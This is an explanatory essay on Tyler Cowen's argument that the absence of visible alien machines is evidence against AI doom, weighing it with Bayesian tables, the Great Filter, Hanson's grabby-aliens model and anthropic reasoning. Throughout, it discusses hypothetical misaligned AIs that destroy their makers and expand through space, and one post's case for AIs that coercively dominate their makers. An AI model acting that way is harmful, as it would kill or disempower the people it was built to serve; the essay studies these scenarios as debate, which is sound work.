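# Tyler Cowen's Fermi-paradox argument against AI doom

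## What did Cowen argue, and what does the argument assume?

Tyler Cowen's Fermi-paradox argument is that the apparent absence of aliens is evidence against a high risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). If advanced AI usually destroyed its makers and then spread through space, we should be able to see its machines around other stars, but we see none. Cowen is an economist at George Mason University, co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution and, in 2023, a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. He has written about AI and about aliens repeatedly, usually in a few paragraphs and sometimes half-jokingly, and his remarks do not all support the same conclusion.

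### AI doom, the Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

Here, AI doom means the outcome in which advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. People who fear it mostly have in mind a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, a very capable system that, without any malice, turns all reachable matter, including people, into paperclips because producing them is its only aim. That aim has no stopping point, so the example extends to astronomy: after using up the Earth, the system would move on to other planets and then other stars. In a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews, excerpted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), Cowen described the worry as one about AI that "may pulp us into paperclips". His subject was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out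 how to do the most good, and he raised the sociological question of how this worry had become intertwined with the movement's work against malaria.

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the vast number of places where civilizations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) traces it to 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Michael Hart seems to have been the first to publish the stronger inference that aliens are not here and therefore do not exist. Hart reasoned in 1975 that intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized it, much as we colonized the Earth. He considered and rejected the alternatives that interstellar travel is infeasible,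 that aliens choose to stay away, that they have not had time to arrive, and that they came but we do not observe them now. David Viewing published a similar argument the same year but concluded that aliens might exist and that we should look for their probes. Cowen has reasoned like Hart at some times and like Viewing at others.

Something must make it rare for dead matter to become a civilization that visibly spreads through space. The economist Robin Hanson called that step, or series of steps, the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, for instance if life almost never starts, or ahead of us, in which case most civilizations that reach our stage go no further. AI is one candidate for a filter ahead. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) presents a paper by Michael Garrett, an astrophysicist at Manchester, on how advanced AI might cut short the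 life of any technological civilization. Bailey's *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023) raises the same possibility for readers who work in intelligence. Such a filter has to be extremely reliable, because even 1% of a very large number of civilizations is a lot. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out that it would do little to resolve the paradox if only 99% of civilizations annihilated themselves.

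Cowen and Garrett both start from our failure to find any sign of alien civilizations. Garrett's paper offers dangerous AI as the explanation, while Cowen takes the lack of signs as evidence that AI is less dangerous than people fear. Their disagreement depends on what an AI does once its makers are gone.

### The argument in six steps

The argument reportedly goes back to a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution and a Bloomberg column. A search found neither text, so the version below is a reconstruction and not in Cowen's words.

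1. Many civilizations have arisen near enough, and long enough ago, for us to see what became of them.
2. Many of them built advanced AI.
3. If AI doom is as likely as the pessimists say, many of those AIs escaped their makers' control.
4. An AI that escapes control expands through space, and the expansion is visible from far away.
5. We see nothing of the kind.
6. So AI doom is less likely than the pessimists say.

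Cowen's other remarks supply some of these steps. He comes close to stating step 1 in a February 2026 interview, where he summarizes the Fermi paradox as "There's all these civilizations out there." Step 2 fits the view he set out in 2022 that simple methods and plenty of data can produce a practical kind of intelligence. Step 3 is his opponents' claim, which he has to grant only for the sake of argument. Step 5 is the usual starting point for discussions of the paradox, though Cowen is less sure of it than most.

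That leaves step 4, which Cowen's argument needs but his remarks on aliens do not defend. Step 4 assumes that the AI wants more matter or energy than one planet holds, that it can cross interstellar distances, and that the result would be visible. The paperclip maximizer meets all three conditions by definition, but a real misaligned AI might not.

A toy calculation, which is not Cowen's, illustrates the argument. Suppose that *N* civilizations within view have built advanced AI, and that each had an independent chance *p* of ending in a machine that visibly expands. The probability that we see nothing is then (1 − *p*)^*N*. With twenty civilizations and *p* at 20%, that probability is about 1%, so a silent sky would be very surprising. If *p* is 2% instead, it is about 67%, and we should expect silence. With a single civilization, even *p* at 20% leaves an 80% chance of silence. The argument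 can therefore lower a high estimate of the danger while barely changing a low one, and it has little force unless *N* is large. Also, *p* is smaller than the chance of doom, since it includes only the dooms that end in visible expansion.

This modest, comparative conclusion fits what Cowen says about AI risk elsewhere. He does not put the risk at zero. In March 2023 he called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility". Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes that phrase and attacks the reasoning around it. In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, Cowen objected to the word "extinction" in the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning that year. Yet in a Bloomberg column that November, Cowen (2023) described the best of the pessimists as people working to make AI safer, and called their work "a project we should continue to encourage".

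Other writers draw different conclusions from the silence, which shows how much the last step depends on which premise one trusts least. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists a version on which, if a civilization could reach artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before going extinct, we would already have seen alien AIs. That version gives up step 2 and concludes that something else kills civilizations before they can build such machines, which should not reassure anyone. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* is closer to Cowen. It treats the empty sky as evidence against "indifferent amoral bots" that consume resources without limit. But it leaves room for quieter forms of self-annihilation, and concludes that there are "a lot of good reasons to worry about the Great Filter".

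Steps 1 to 5 don't favor Cowen's conclusion over the other explanations. We see no expanding AIs, so something in the chain is wrong. Civilizations may be rare, or seldom build AI, or build AI that kills them and doesn't expand into space. Step 6 follows only if one is more confident in steps 1, 2 and 4 than in the pessimists' estimate.

### The ChatGPT post and its gloomier lesson

In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Cowen drew a lesson from it that is close to the opposite of his later argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Broader implications of ChatGPT* (2022), he denied that the chatbot was converging on human-like intelligence, but he was impressed that "fairly simple statistical models" and a great deal of training data could produce something so practical. If so, he reasoned, aliens do not need a "special box" in their heads to become cognitively sophisticated,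 since experience can take them a long way. That makes intelligent aliens more probable, which sharpens the Fermi paradox. Since there is presumably some chance that the Great Filter lies ahead of us, he concluded that we should be "more pessimistic about the future survival of humankind".

The argument is compressed but coherent. The step from animal cleverness to technological intelligence is one of the past steps that might have filtered out most life before it could form a detectable civilization. If intelligence arises easily, that step cannot filter out much. We still see no other civilizations, so the remaining steps must filter out more than we would otherwise think, and some of those steps are in our future.

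The silence was bad news for us in the 2022 argument, but it is good news, at least about AI, in the 2023 one. Both arguments start from the idea that if intelligence arises easily, there should be more civilizations. More civilizations would make the silence more puzzling, which was the 2022 point, and would also increase *N* in the calculation above, which strengthens the 2023 argument.

Cowen can consistently hold both views. An empty sky might lower humanity's overall chances of survival while also making it more likely that, if humanity dies out, the cause will be something that leaves no trace, such as a war, rather than an AI that spreads across the galaxy. Someone who accepted both inferences would worry less about expanding AI but more about survival in general, which is a strange position from which to tell other people to calm down. The argument also doesn't rule out an AI that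 kills its makers and then never expands, which would fit the 2022 post.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that once we treat the scientific uncertainties properly, it was never unlikely that we would be alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe. They conclude that the Fermi paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about human survival. Cowen could welcome that conclusion, but it depends on their claim about our being alone, which removes step 1 of his argument.

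Cowen's older view that "we won't leave the galaxy" bears on step 4. It was one of the topics of his conversation with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, recorded in September 2018 and released as Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018). If other civilizations also stay in their home galaxies, we still need to explain why distant galaxies are empty, but the emptiness of our own is evidence only about civilizations that began here. The Fermi argument then requires either that AIs leave their home galaxies even though their makers do not, or that the Milky Way alone contains enough civilizations to make its silence informative.

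### Probes that may already be here

Cowen is not certain that we have seen no sign of aliens. In *Take Those UFO Sightings More Seriously*, Cowen (2020) looked at the case for investigating recent videos of unidentified flying objects, and late that year he put the chance that some sightings were of alien origin at 5%. He returned to the subject in 2023, the year of the AI argument, after a congressional hearing. In *Are UFOs a threat to national security?*, he wrote that he did not believe the testimony that the US government holds alien bodies, but found it striking that nobody in the room challenged Ryan Graves, a former Navy pilot who reported years of sightings of craft that hover and move fast with no visible propulsion.

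Cowen gave his fullest account of what such objects might be in a blog post that Hanson quoted at length on Overcoming Bias. His "best bet" was unmanned drone probes with very general software instructions to look for major power sources, send information back, and run away if anyone approaches. In his scenario, the probes are probably everywhere in the galaxy and may come from several civilizations. They do not destroy us because "highly destructive species already have blown themselves up", which leaves the more peaceful ones to send out drones. Cowen added that the sightings probably are not alien and that the whole exercise was fantasy.

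If one only counts probabilities, this hardly weakens step 5. Someone who gives alien probes a 5% or 10% chance of being here still thinks it 95% or 90% likely that nobody is here, and can make the same argument with slightly less confidence.

The trouble is more with the picture of the galaxy that comes along with the probes. In that picture machines have spread everywhere and the only trace of them is some ambiguous footage, whereas step 4 requires that spreading machines be obvious. Hanson made a related complaint: if the probes are everywhere and come from many places, Cowen owes an explanation of why they "haven't made a big visible mark on the universe". Cowen could reply that a discreet survey probe and a paperclip maximizer are different things, and that only the second would dismantle stars. I think that reply, or something like it, is available to him. -

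 It makes the two views formally consistent.

A harder objection to answer is that Cowen's selection story removes species that destroy themselves, but not a misaligned AI that kills its makers and survives. To arrive at a galaxy of peaceful probes, Cowen has to assume that such AIs seldom arise or seldom spread, which is what the Fermi argument is meant to establish. The species that destroyed themselves are also a bad sign for humans, whatever weapon they used. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, doubted the selection story for another reason. Hanson argued that even animals fight or hold back depending on circumstances, so an advanced civilization is unlikely to be permanently warlike or permanently peaceful, and that if aliens are here and have not killed us, they have some reason for it.

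Cowen may not mind that his argument leaves questions open. In a Marginal Revolution post about what he calls "once-and-for-allism", he listed UFOs and AI among the topics that people settle prematurely so they can stop thinking about them.

### Cowen in 2026

By February 2026 Cowen put the probability of alien probes at about 10%, though he told the hosts of The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)* (2026) that the figure depended on his mood and was not very scientific. He now supposed that "some kind of AI" governs the probes, that they have probably been here a long time, and that they will probably neither destroy us nor help us. He also offered the probes as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox, since they would mean that the aliens are already here.

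In the same interview, Cowen gave two reasons for dismissing the idea that AI will kill us, neither of which involves the Fermi paradox. He does not expect AI ever to improve itself very quickly without human direction, and he answered the fear of losing control by saying that "humans have never controlled the world". If the first reason is right, the pessimists' scenario fails before any machine leaves its planet, so someone who accepts it has little need for evidence from space. That reason is also hard to reconcile with the AI-governed probes, which would presumably be light years from anyone who could direct them.

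Two months later, in Marginal Revolution's *How should you change your life decisions if we are being watched*, Cowen asked what a sensible person should do on learning that alien probes are watching. He suggested lowering one's ambitions slightly. In one of the scenarios behind this advice, the aliens might be here to cap human achievement, keeping us on Earth and out of the galaxy without otherwise harming us. Aliens who did that to every young civilization would presumably hold back its AIs as well. The sky would then look empty however often AI had killed its makers, so step 5 could be true without supporting step 6.

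## Does an empty sky count against AI doom in particular?

Cowen's argument relies on our seeing no AIs that escaped their makers. But AIs that obey their makers could also cross space, as could the makers themselves, and we see none of those either. If every kind of advanced civilization would be visible, then the empty sky is a puzzle about civilizations in general and gives no particular evidence about those that lost control of their AIs.

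### The symmetry objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), one of the best-known pessimists about AI, made this objection in a tweet on 18 February. He called the Fermi paradox "orthogonal to AI issues", or independent of them, because it arises whether evolved creatures or superintelligences are "eating the stars". He added that either can build fast probes. Nothing connects the tweet with Cowen, and Yudkowsky may not have known of his argument.

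A commenter on *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* made the same point by reversing that post's argument. In the reversed version, some civilizations among so many stars must have wanted to expand until they reached us. None did, so something destroys civilizations, and AI is a likely cause. The commenter thought both arguments equally unsound, because the reversed one doesn't explain why we see no AIs and the original doesn't explain why we see no civilizations that survived AI. The commenter concluded that the empty sky shows only that other star systems are less like ours than we assumed.

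The simplest version of Cowen's argument fails because it counts the absence of alien machines as evidence against doom but ignores the absence of civilizations that survived AI. But the silence would be irrelevant only if civilizations that lose control of their AI and civilizations that keep it were equally likely to spread where we can see them.

### Would a civilization in control hold back?

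Contributors to LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, discussed this question well before 2023. Some of them took the silence as evidence against misaligned AI, because a system whose only goal is to get more of something can take whatever it reaches, whereas an AI that serves its makers has to follow rules, such as leaving inhabited planets alone. Evolved creatures also sometimes value restraint for its own sake, as humans do when they leave wilderness unused. A goal produced by a botched design would rarely include anything like that.

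Their opponents replied that the rules would barely limit expansion. Most planets presumably have no life on them, and probes can avoid the few that do and still spread across the galaxy. An AI that serves its makers would also want to expand to other stars, since more matter and energy would give the makers more of whatever they value. It might want to get there before a hostile AI did.

Slow expansion alone does not help Cowen's side. Ivliev (2026) estimates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that probes moving at 1% of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of its age. A civilization that expands cautiously, or starts a few million years late, ends up just as widespread. To leave the sky empty, the civilization and every faction within it that could launch a probe must hold back permanently.

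Even if all this is true, Cowen's argument could still work, because it requires only that civilizations in control of their AI hold back from expanding through space more often than paperclip maximizers do. That seems plausible, since a paperclip maximizer by definition never holds back. How strongly this supports the argument depends on the size of the difference.

### A worked example

Let *N* be the expected number of civilizations that we could see if they expanded. Let *d* be the share of them that lose control to AI. Let *m* be the chance that a civilization which loses control ends in visible expansion, and *c* the same chance for a civilization which keeps control. The expected number of visible expansions is then *N*(*dm* + (1 − *d*)*c*), and if they happen independently, the probability that we see none at all is

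exp(−*N*(*dm* + (1 − *d*)*c*)).

On the "high doom" hypothesis, 90% of civilizations lose control (*d* = 0.9), and on the "low doom" hypothesis, 10% do (*d* = 0.1). Suppose we start out thinking the two are equally likely, and that *N* is 3. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

| Assumption | *m* | *c* | Chance of silence, high doom | Chance of silence, low doom | High doom, after seeing silence |
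|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations in control often hold back | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 19% |
| They always hold back | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Control makes no difference | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 50% |
| Misaligned AIs hold back more | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 81% |
| As in the first row, but with a 50% chance that *N* is near zero | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 45% |

In the first row, the silence is about four times as probable under low doom as under high doom. This likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another, lowers the probability of high doom from 50% to 19%. The general formula for the ratio is exp(0.8*N*(*m* − *c*)), where 0.8 is the gap between the two values of *d*. When *m* and *c* are equal, the ratio is 1 and the silence changes nothing, so Yudkowsky's word "orthogonal" is exactly right.

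The simple argument tacitly assumes the second row, as does the toy calculation given earlier, which left out civilizations that keep control. Including them weakens the argument somewhat, even under assumptions that favor Cowen. If the difference between *m* and *c* is small, the argument loses most of its force. With *m* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.8, the probability of high doom falls only to 44%.

A large *N* makes the likelihood ratio enormous, but that doesn't by itself rescue the argument. If *N* is 1,000 and *m* and *c* keep their first-row values, the chance of silence is about e^−840 under high doom and e^−360 under low doom. Both chances are so small that a silent sky is a better reason to reject the values of *m* and *c* than to favor low doom. Perhaps hardly any civilizations expand visibly, whether or not they keep control. For a silent sky in a crowded universe to count specifically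 against doom, civilizations that keep control must almost never expand.

### AI as the Great Filter

The fourth row, with *m* and *c* swapped, reverses Cowen's conclusion. If civilizations that keep control usually spread and those that lose it usually vanish, then an empty sky suggests that most civilizations lost control. People who suspect that AI is the Great Filter interpret the silence this way.

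Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, gives a quantitative version of the argument. Because AI develops faster than space travel, Garrett expects a typical civilization to meet superintelligence while it still lives on one planet and has nowhere else to go. That would leave it detectable by radio for perhaps 100 to 200 years. Garrett puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in the Galaxy are transmitting at a given time. The equation multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions (stars with planets, planets with life, and so on) and by how long a transmitting civilization lasts. With optimistic fractions, the result is about 0.01 times the lifetime in years, or one or two civilizations, which radio surveys could easily miss.

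That calculation explains why we do not hear the makers, but not why we do not see the AI that killed them. Garrett grants that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the whole Galaxy, then takes the absence of such civilizations as further support for a filter. But if superintelligence is the filter, its makers' deaths would not stop it from expanding. Centauri Dreams raised this problem in its coverage of the paper. Even *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* begins by conceding that a misaligned AI cannot be the filter in the normal sense, because it is itself "a potentially-expanding technological civilisation". The post then looks for an exception in faster-than-light travel, for which there is no evidence.

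Bailey, who also proposes AI as the filter, has a similar problem. He expects an advanced AI to seek resources and power because they help with almost any final goal, and he imagines an alien AI moving through the cosmos and extinguishing any biological rivals that make themselves known. He admits that there is no astrobiological evidence for this. An AI of that kind has the high *m* that Cowen's argument needs.

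Anyone defending the swapped case has to explain why an AI would destroy its makers and then stay at home. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio, writing in Scientific American in 2024, suggested that machine intelligence might have no drive to expand, since natural selection did not shape it. The Earth scientist Craig Walton, in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, finds this contrived when it is combined with extinction, because every AI aggressive enough to eliminate its creators would then have to lose all interest in expansion immediately afterwards. Walton adds that any machines that copy themselves across the Galaxy will copy imperfectly and diverge, so natural selection would favour the ones that spread.

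A less contrived possibility is that the AI dies too. Garrett mentions AI-run weapons starting a nuclear war before any machine can survive without people, and Walton allows that the arrival of superintelligence might kill both the machines and their makers. But to explain an empty sky, the machines would have to die early. In a comment on Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), a user called turchin pointed out that an AI might launch simple self-copying probes before it broke down. If many AIs had failed in this way, at least one would probably have sent out probes, which would go on consuming the universe without it.

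There are ways to make *m* small, but each needs a mechanism that works nearly every time. This makes Cowen's ordering, with *m* above *c*, somewhat more plausible than the reverse, but nobody has an observation to support it.

### The sky as evidence for domination

A 2026 LessWrong post, *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, revives the swapped case without relying on extinction. It starts from the premise that either humanity is first or something regularly stops civilizations like ours from leaving a large mark on the cosmos. The post argues that large-scale space industry needs enormous computing power, and that anyone with that much would build human-level AI first because it becomes profitable sooner. Civilizations would therefore develop advanced AI before they became visible. Biological creatures left to themselves would never all agree to stay small, so the post concludes that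 an AI must be holding them back, most likely by coercion. On this reading, the silence is evidence against futures in which AI leaves people free to pursue their own ambitions. Such a permanent loss of control counts as AI doom even if everyone lives comfortably.

One commenter repeated, almost word for word, Yudkowsky's point that we see no large AI-based civilizations either, so whether AIs dominate their makers is "an orthogonal issue". The answer was that the silence would need two explanations if the makers stayed free, since both they and their AIs would have to stay small, but only one if the AIs dominated. A dominant AI could have one fixed preference and enforce it for ever, which a quarrelling population could not do.

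A dominant AI may well be more consistent than a population, but it could enforce expansion as reliably as restraint. The sky would not look empty if even one expansionist AI were in our neighbourhood. The post's argument therefore works only if nearly all dominant AIs prefer a small footprint, and its only reason for thinking so is that the sky is empty. Someone who expects paperclip maximizers could use the same premise about consistency to argue for a high *m*.

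Darren J. (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, draws a more comforting conclusion from the absence of alien machines. He proposes that intelligent species dwindle because they stop having enough children, and that their machines stop working once nobody is left to use them. He reasons that if machines could become conscious, we would see them colonizing the universe, so they will remain tools. His conclusion resembles Cowen's, but it relies on the weak assumption that machines must be conscious to colonize the universe. A self-copying probe needs fuel, materials and instructions, but no one has shown that it also needs to be conscious.

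### How many civilizations could we have seen?

The last row of the table may matter most. If we start with an even chance that *N* is near zero, the silence lowers the probability of high doom only from 50% to 45%, but raises the probability that *N* is near zero from 50% to 83%. The easiest explanation for an empty sky is that nobody is there, so the silence mostly lowers our estimate of *N* and changes our view of *d* only a little.

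Sandberg, Drexler and Ord make the case for taking an *N* near zero seriously. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, they argue that the paradox comes from putting a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. In their toy example, intelligent life at a star depends on nine independent factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and an empty one is practically impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to empty it.

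The real uncertainties are far wider, above all for how often life begins. The three authors model that rate with a distribution centred on an optimistic one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Before accounting for the silence, they get a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for it raises these to between 53% and 99.6% and between 39% and 85%. The low ends come from the failure to find signals from nearby stars, which hardly matters, and the high ends from the absence of settlement in our part of the Galaxy.

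*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* also calculates how much the silence should change our estimate of each factor that could explain it. The estimate for how often life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the evidence used, while the estimate for a civilization's typical lifetime falls by roughly half at most. The paper therefore concludes that the silence gives no grounds for pessimism about our survival.

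The worked example gives a similar result if *N* is that uncertain. If *m* stays at 0.9 and *c* at 0.3, but *N* is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from one ten-billionth to ten billion, the probability of high doom drops from 50% to 49%. Silence is almost certain under both hypotheses when *N* is tiny, and almost impossible under both when *N* is huge. The probability of silence differs much between the hypotheses only when *N* is around 1, and *N* is unlikely to be in that range.

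Critics of the paper object to how it treats the origin of life. It gives the other factors fixed limits taken roughly from published estimates, but gives this one a tail that extends down through dozens of orders of magnitude, and the critics see no good reason for making it so long. They also suspect that the method is biased towards an empty sky, because a fraction can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so every added uncertainty lowers the result.

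The 38% depends entirely on that tail. If every other factor takes the lowest value the paper allows, the expected number of civilizations in the Galaxy is 0.00001 times the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. If that fraction is at least one in a hundred, the expected number is at least 10^−7. The paper counts us as alone in the observable universe only if the expected number is below 10^−10, so the 38% becomes zero.

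The critics think a fraction that high is reasonable, partly because life appeared early on Earth. The paper answers that observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began, which weakens the evidence from life's early start. One planet is too small a sample to settle the dispute. But the critics need grounds for confidence that the tail is short, not just that the paper makes it too long, and the chemistry of life's origin does not yet provide them.

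If they are right, the universe is crowded, as Cowen assumes, but silence would then cast doubt on visible expansion of every kind. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord acknowledge that their conclusion about our survival fails if our uncertainty about the early steps covers less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if we are radically unsure what share of civilizations become detectable. In the worked example that share is *dm* + (1 − *d*)*c*. Someone who thinks it could be one in a trillion can explain the silence without assuming life is rare, but then has to explain why even civilizations that keep control almost never become detectable.

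### From alien failure rates to ours

Even if we could infer from the silence what share of alien civilizations lose control to AI, we would still have to work out what that share implies about our own risk. If humanity is a typical civilization, our risk equals that share. In the first row of the table, our risk starts at 50%, the average of 90% and 10%, and the silence lowers it to about 25%. With an even chance that *N* is near zero, the silence lowers it only to 46%.

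Bailey would accept typicality, since he treats the Earth as a representative sample of rocky planets. But similar planets can still produce different AIs. Today's leading systems learn from an enormous body of human writing, and the companies and states that build them are racing one another. One commenter on Walton's post wondered whether alien civilizations also develop something like our language models first, but admitted that this was speculation without data.

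How much the alien record bears on our own risk depends on why one expects doom. Some pessimists think that controlling a mind much cleverer than its makers is close to impossible for anyone. Every civilization would face that difficulty, so a low alien failure rate would be strong evidence against their view. Others think the problem is solvable but that humanity is rushing it. Even if they learned that nine in ten alien civilizations had succeeded, they could still worry that ours would be like the tenth.

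## Would we see expanding AIs, or be here to look?

The calculations so far assume that we would be here to see an alien AI that had expanded in our direction. But a fast AI would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion, and nobody like us could evolve on a planet that it had already taken apart. Young civilizations would then nearly always see an empty sky, even if expanding AIs were common. Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, credits a reader of his blog with suggesting this in 2008. Robin Hanson and three co-authors later built a model based on the idea.

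### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, prevent new civilizations from arising there, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. The definition doesn't require them to be biological, so a paperclip maximizer that has killed its makers would qualify just as the makers' descendants would.

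The model has three parameters, and a different observation fixes each one.

The chance that a planet has produced a civilization by time *t* grows as *t*^*n*, where *n* is the number of hard steps it must complete. A hard step is one that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable, as the origin of life may. On the few planets that complete every step, the steps are roughly evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability, so Earth's history gives a rough estimate of *n*. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left in which complex life can survive, out of a habitable window of about 5.4 billion, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared within about 0.4 billion years of the start of that window, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues take six as their central value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

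Today's date determines the model's rate at which grabby civilizations appear. The model assumes that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that we didn't appear at an unusual time. So our date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is roughly a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations start.

We see no expanding civilizations, which suggests that any that exist expand quickly. Slow expanders would be hard to miss, because most of the regions they had transformed would look much larger than the full Moon. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, more than three quarters of new grabby civilizations would already be able to see another one. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit our observations badly, and the paper concludes that grabby aliens spread at more than half the speed of light.

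With these values, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. They appear about once per million galaxies, and our descendants would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We cannot see most of the regions they control because their light has not reached us yet.

The main argument for the model is that it explains why we are so early. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some by trillions of years, and hard steps make late arrivals more likely. Unless there are very few hard steps and planets stop being habitable fairly soon, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today. Grabby aliens set a deadline, since a civilization has to arise before they fill the universe. Hanson still keeps other explanations open, warning in *Beware Cosmic Errors* that long-distance travel may be harder than it seems, or that hidden disasters may be wiping out whole regions.

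The model also casts doubt on Cowen's first premise, that many civilizations have arisen where we could see what became of them. At the central estimate, we should expect even one earlier civilization in our galaxy's history only if quiet civilizations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. If the ratio is lower, we probably have no neighbors to learn from. If it is higher, Cowen is right that AIs seldom kill their makers and then spread, but civilizations that keep control of their AI hardly ever spread either.

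### How long would an expanding AI be in view?

Suppose an AI starts to expand at distance *D* and its front moves at speed *v*. Its first light reaches us after *D*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, and the front reaches us after *D*/*v*. We can therefore watch it coming for

*D*(1/*v* − 1/*c*).

If an AI started expanding toward us from a billion light years away, it would arrive a billion years after the first light from its expansion if it travelled at half the speed of light, but only about ten million years after that light if it travelled at 99% of light speed.

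A short window would matter less if we could have evolved at any time, but we could only have evolved where no front had yet arrived. We could see an expansion that started *t* years ago if it began within a distance of *ct*, and it would already have reached us if it began within *vt*. Those distances are the radii of two balls centred on us, and the smaller ball fills (*v*/*c*)³ of the larger one. This fraction is the same for every *t*, so it also holds for the past as a whole, even if expansions have become more frequent over time.

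| Speed of the front | Time in view, from a billion light years away | Share of starts that would already have displaced us | Share that we could see coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 1 billion years | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.9*c* | 110 million years | 73% | 27% |
| 0.99*c* | 10 million years | 97% | 3% |

The derivation assumes a static universe in which expansions are equally likely to start anywhere. Cosmic expansion does not change the fractions if the front keeps a constant speed relative to the galaxies around it, as Hanson and colleagues assume.

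Only the cases in the last column can supply the kind of evidence Cowen needs, because in all the others we would not have been here to observe anything. If every civilization in the universe ended in a paperclip maximizer that spread at 0.99*c*, the survivors would mostly see what we see. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* describes a faster-than-light AI, which is the limiting case in which the last column falls to zero and only the first civilization is ever around to look.

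The table also assumes that we would recognize an expansion if its light had reached us. If machines spread quietly, as Ivliev proposes, even slow ones could be within our view unnoticed, and the silence would be even weaker evidence against AI doom.

### The galaxies next door

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* rejects this reply. It notes that our local group of galaxies is only about 20 million light years across and contains over a trillion stars, many as old as the Sun, so an AI that arose there would have had plenty of time to reach us. A commenter on Aaronson's post made a similar objection about the Milky Way, which is only about 100,000 light years wide and so has its own Fermi paradox.

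Galaxies are old enough to have produced expanding AIs, but a selection effect limits what we could observe. An AI crossing the Milky Way at half the speed of light would be visible for at most 100,000 years before it reached us. Unless it had started very recently, it would already have displaced us, so any civilization that can ask the question lives in a galaxy where this did not happen. The age of galaxies does suggest that expanding AIs are rare per galaxy, because if a typical galaxy had produced one by now, hardly anyone would still be free to look. The grabby aliens model already puts them at one per million galaxies, so it predicts an empty Local Group.

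*Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox* points out that most probes able to reach us by now from more distant galaxies would have had to leave billions of years ago, when advanced life was much rarer. With six hard steps and no interference between civilizations, only 1 in 64 of the civilizations that appear by today would have appeared by the time the universe was half its present age.

A slowly expanding AI would be visible for much longer before it reached us. One spreading at 1% of the speed of light from the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, would be in view for about 250 million years. Almost no slow expander whose light could have reached us would have had time to displace us. Moore (2022), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, a review of the paper, says that, in general, the slower civilizations expand, the more likely we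 are to see them. So the fact that we see none is evidence against slow, visible AIs. It is weakest as evidence against an AI that spreads as fast as physics allows, as a paperclip maximizer presumably would.

### Two ways of counting observers

Whether it matters that we could not have observed the missing cases depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

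Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in our reference class, the group of observers we might have been. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should reason as if we were drawn from all possible observers, which favors worlds with more observers in our situation.

Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. In the quiet world, nobody expands. In the crowded world, AIs spread at 0.9*c*, and an average of two started expanding near enough and long enough ago for light from the start of their expansion to have reached any given place. Each world has 1,000 places where a civilization like ours would have appeared by now if nothing interfered.

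In the quiet world, all 1,000 civilizations appear and see an empty sky. In the crowded world, AIs reach about 767 of the 1,000 places before a civilization can appear there. Of the 233 civilizations that do appear, about 98 see an AI coming and 135 see nothing.

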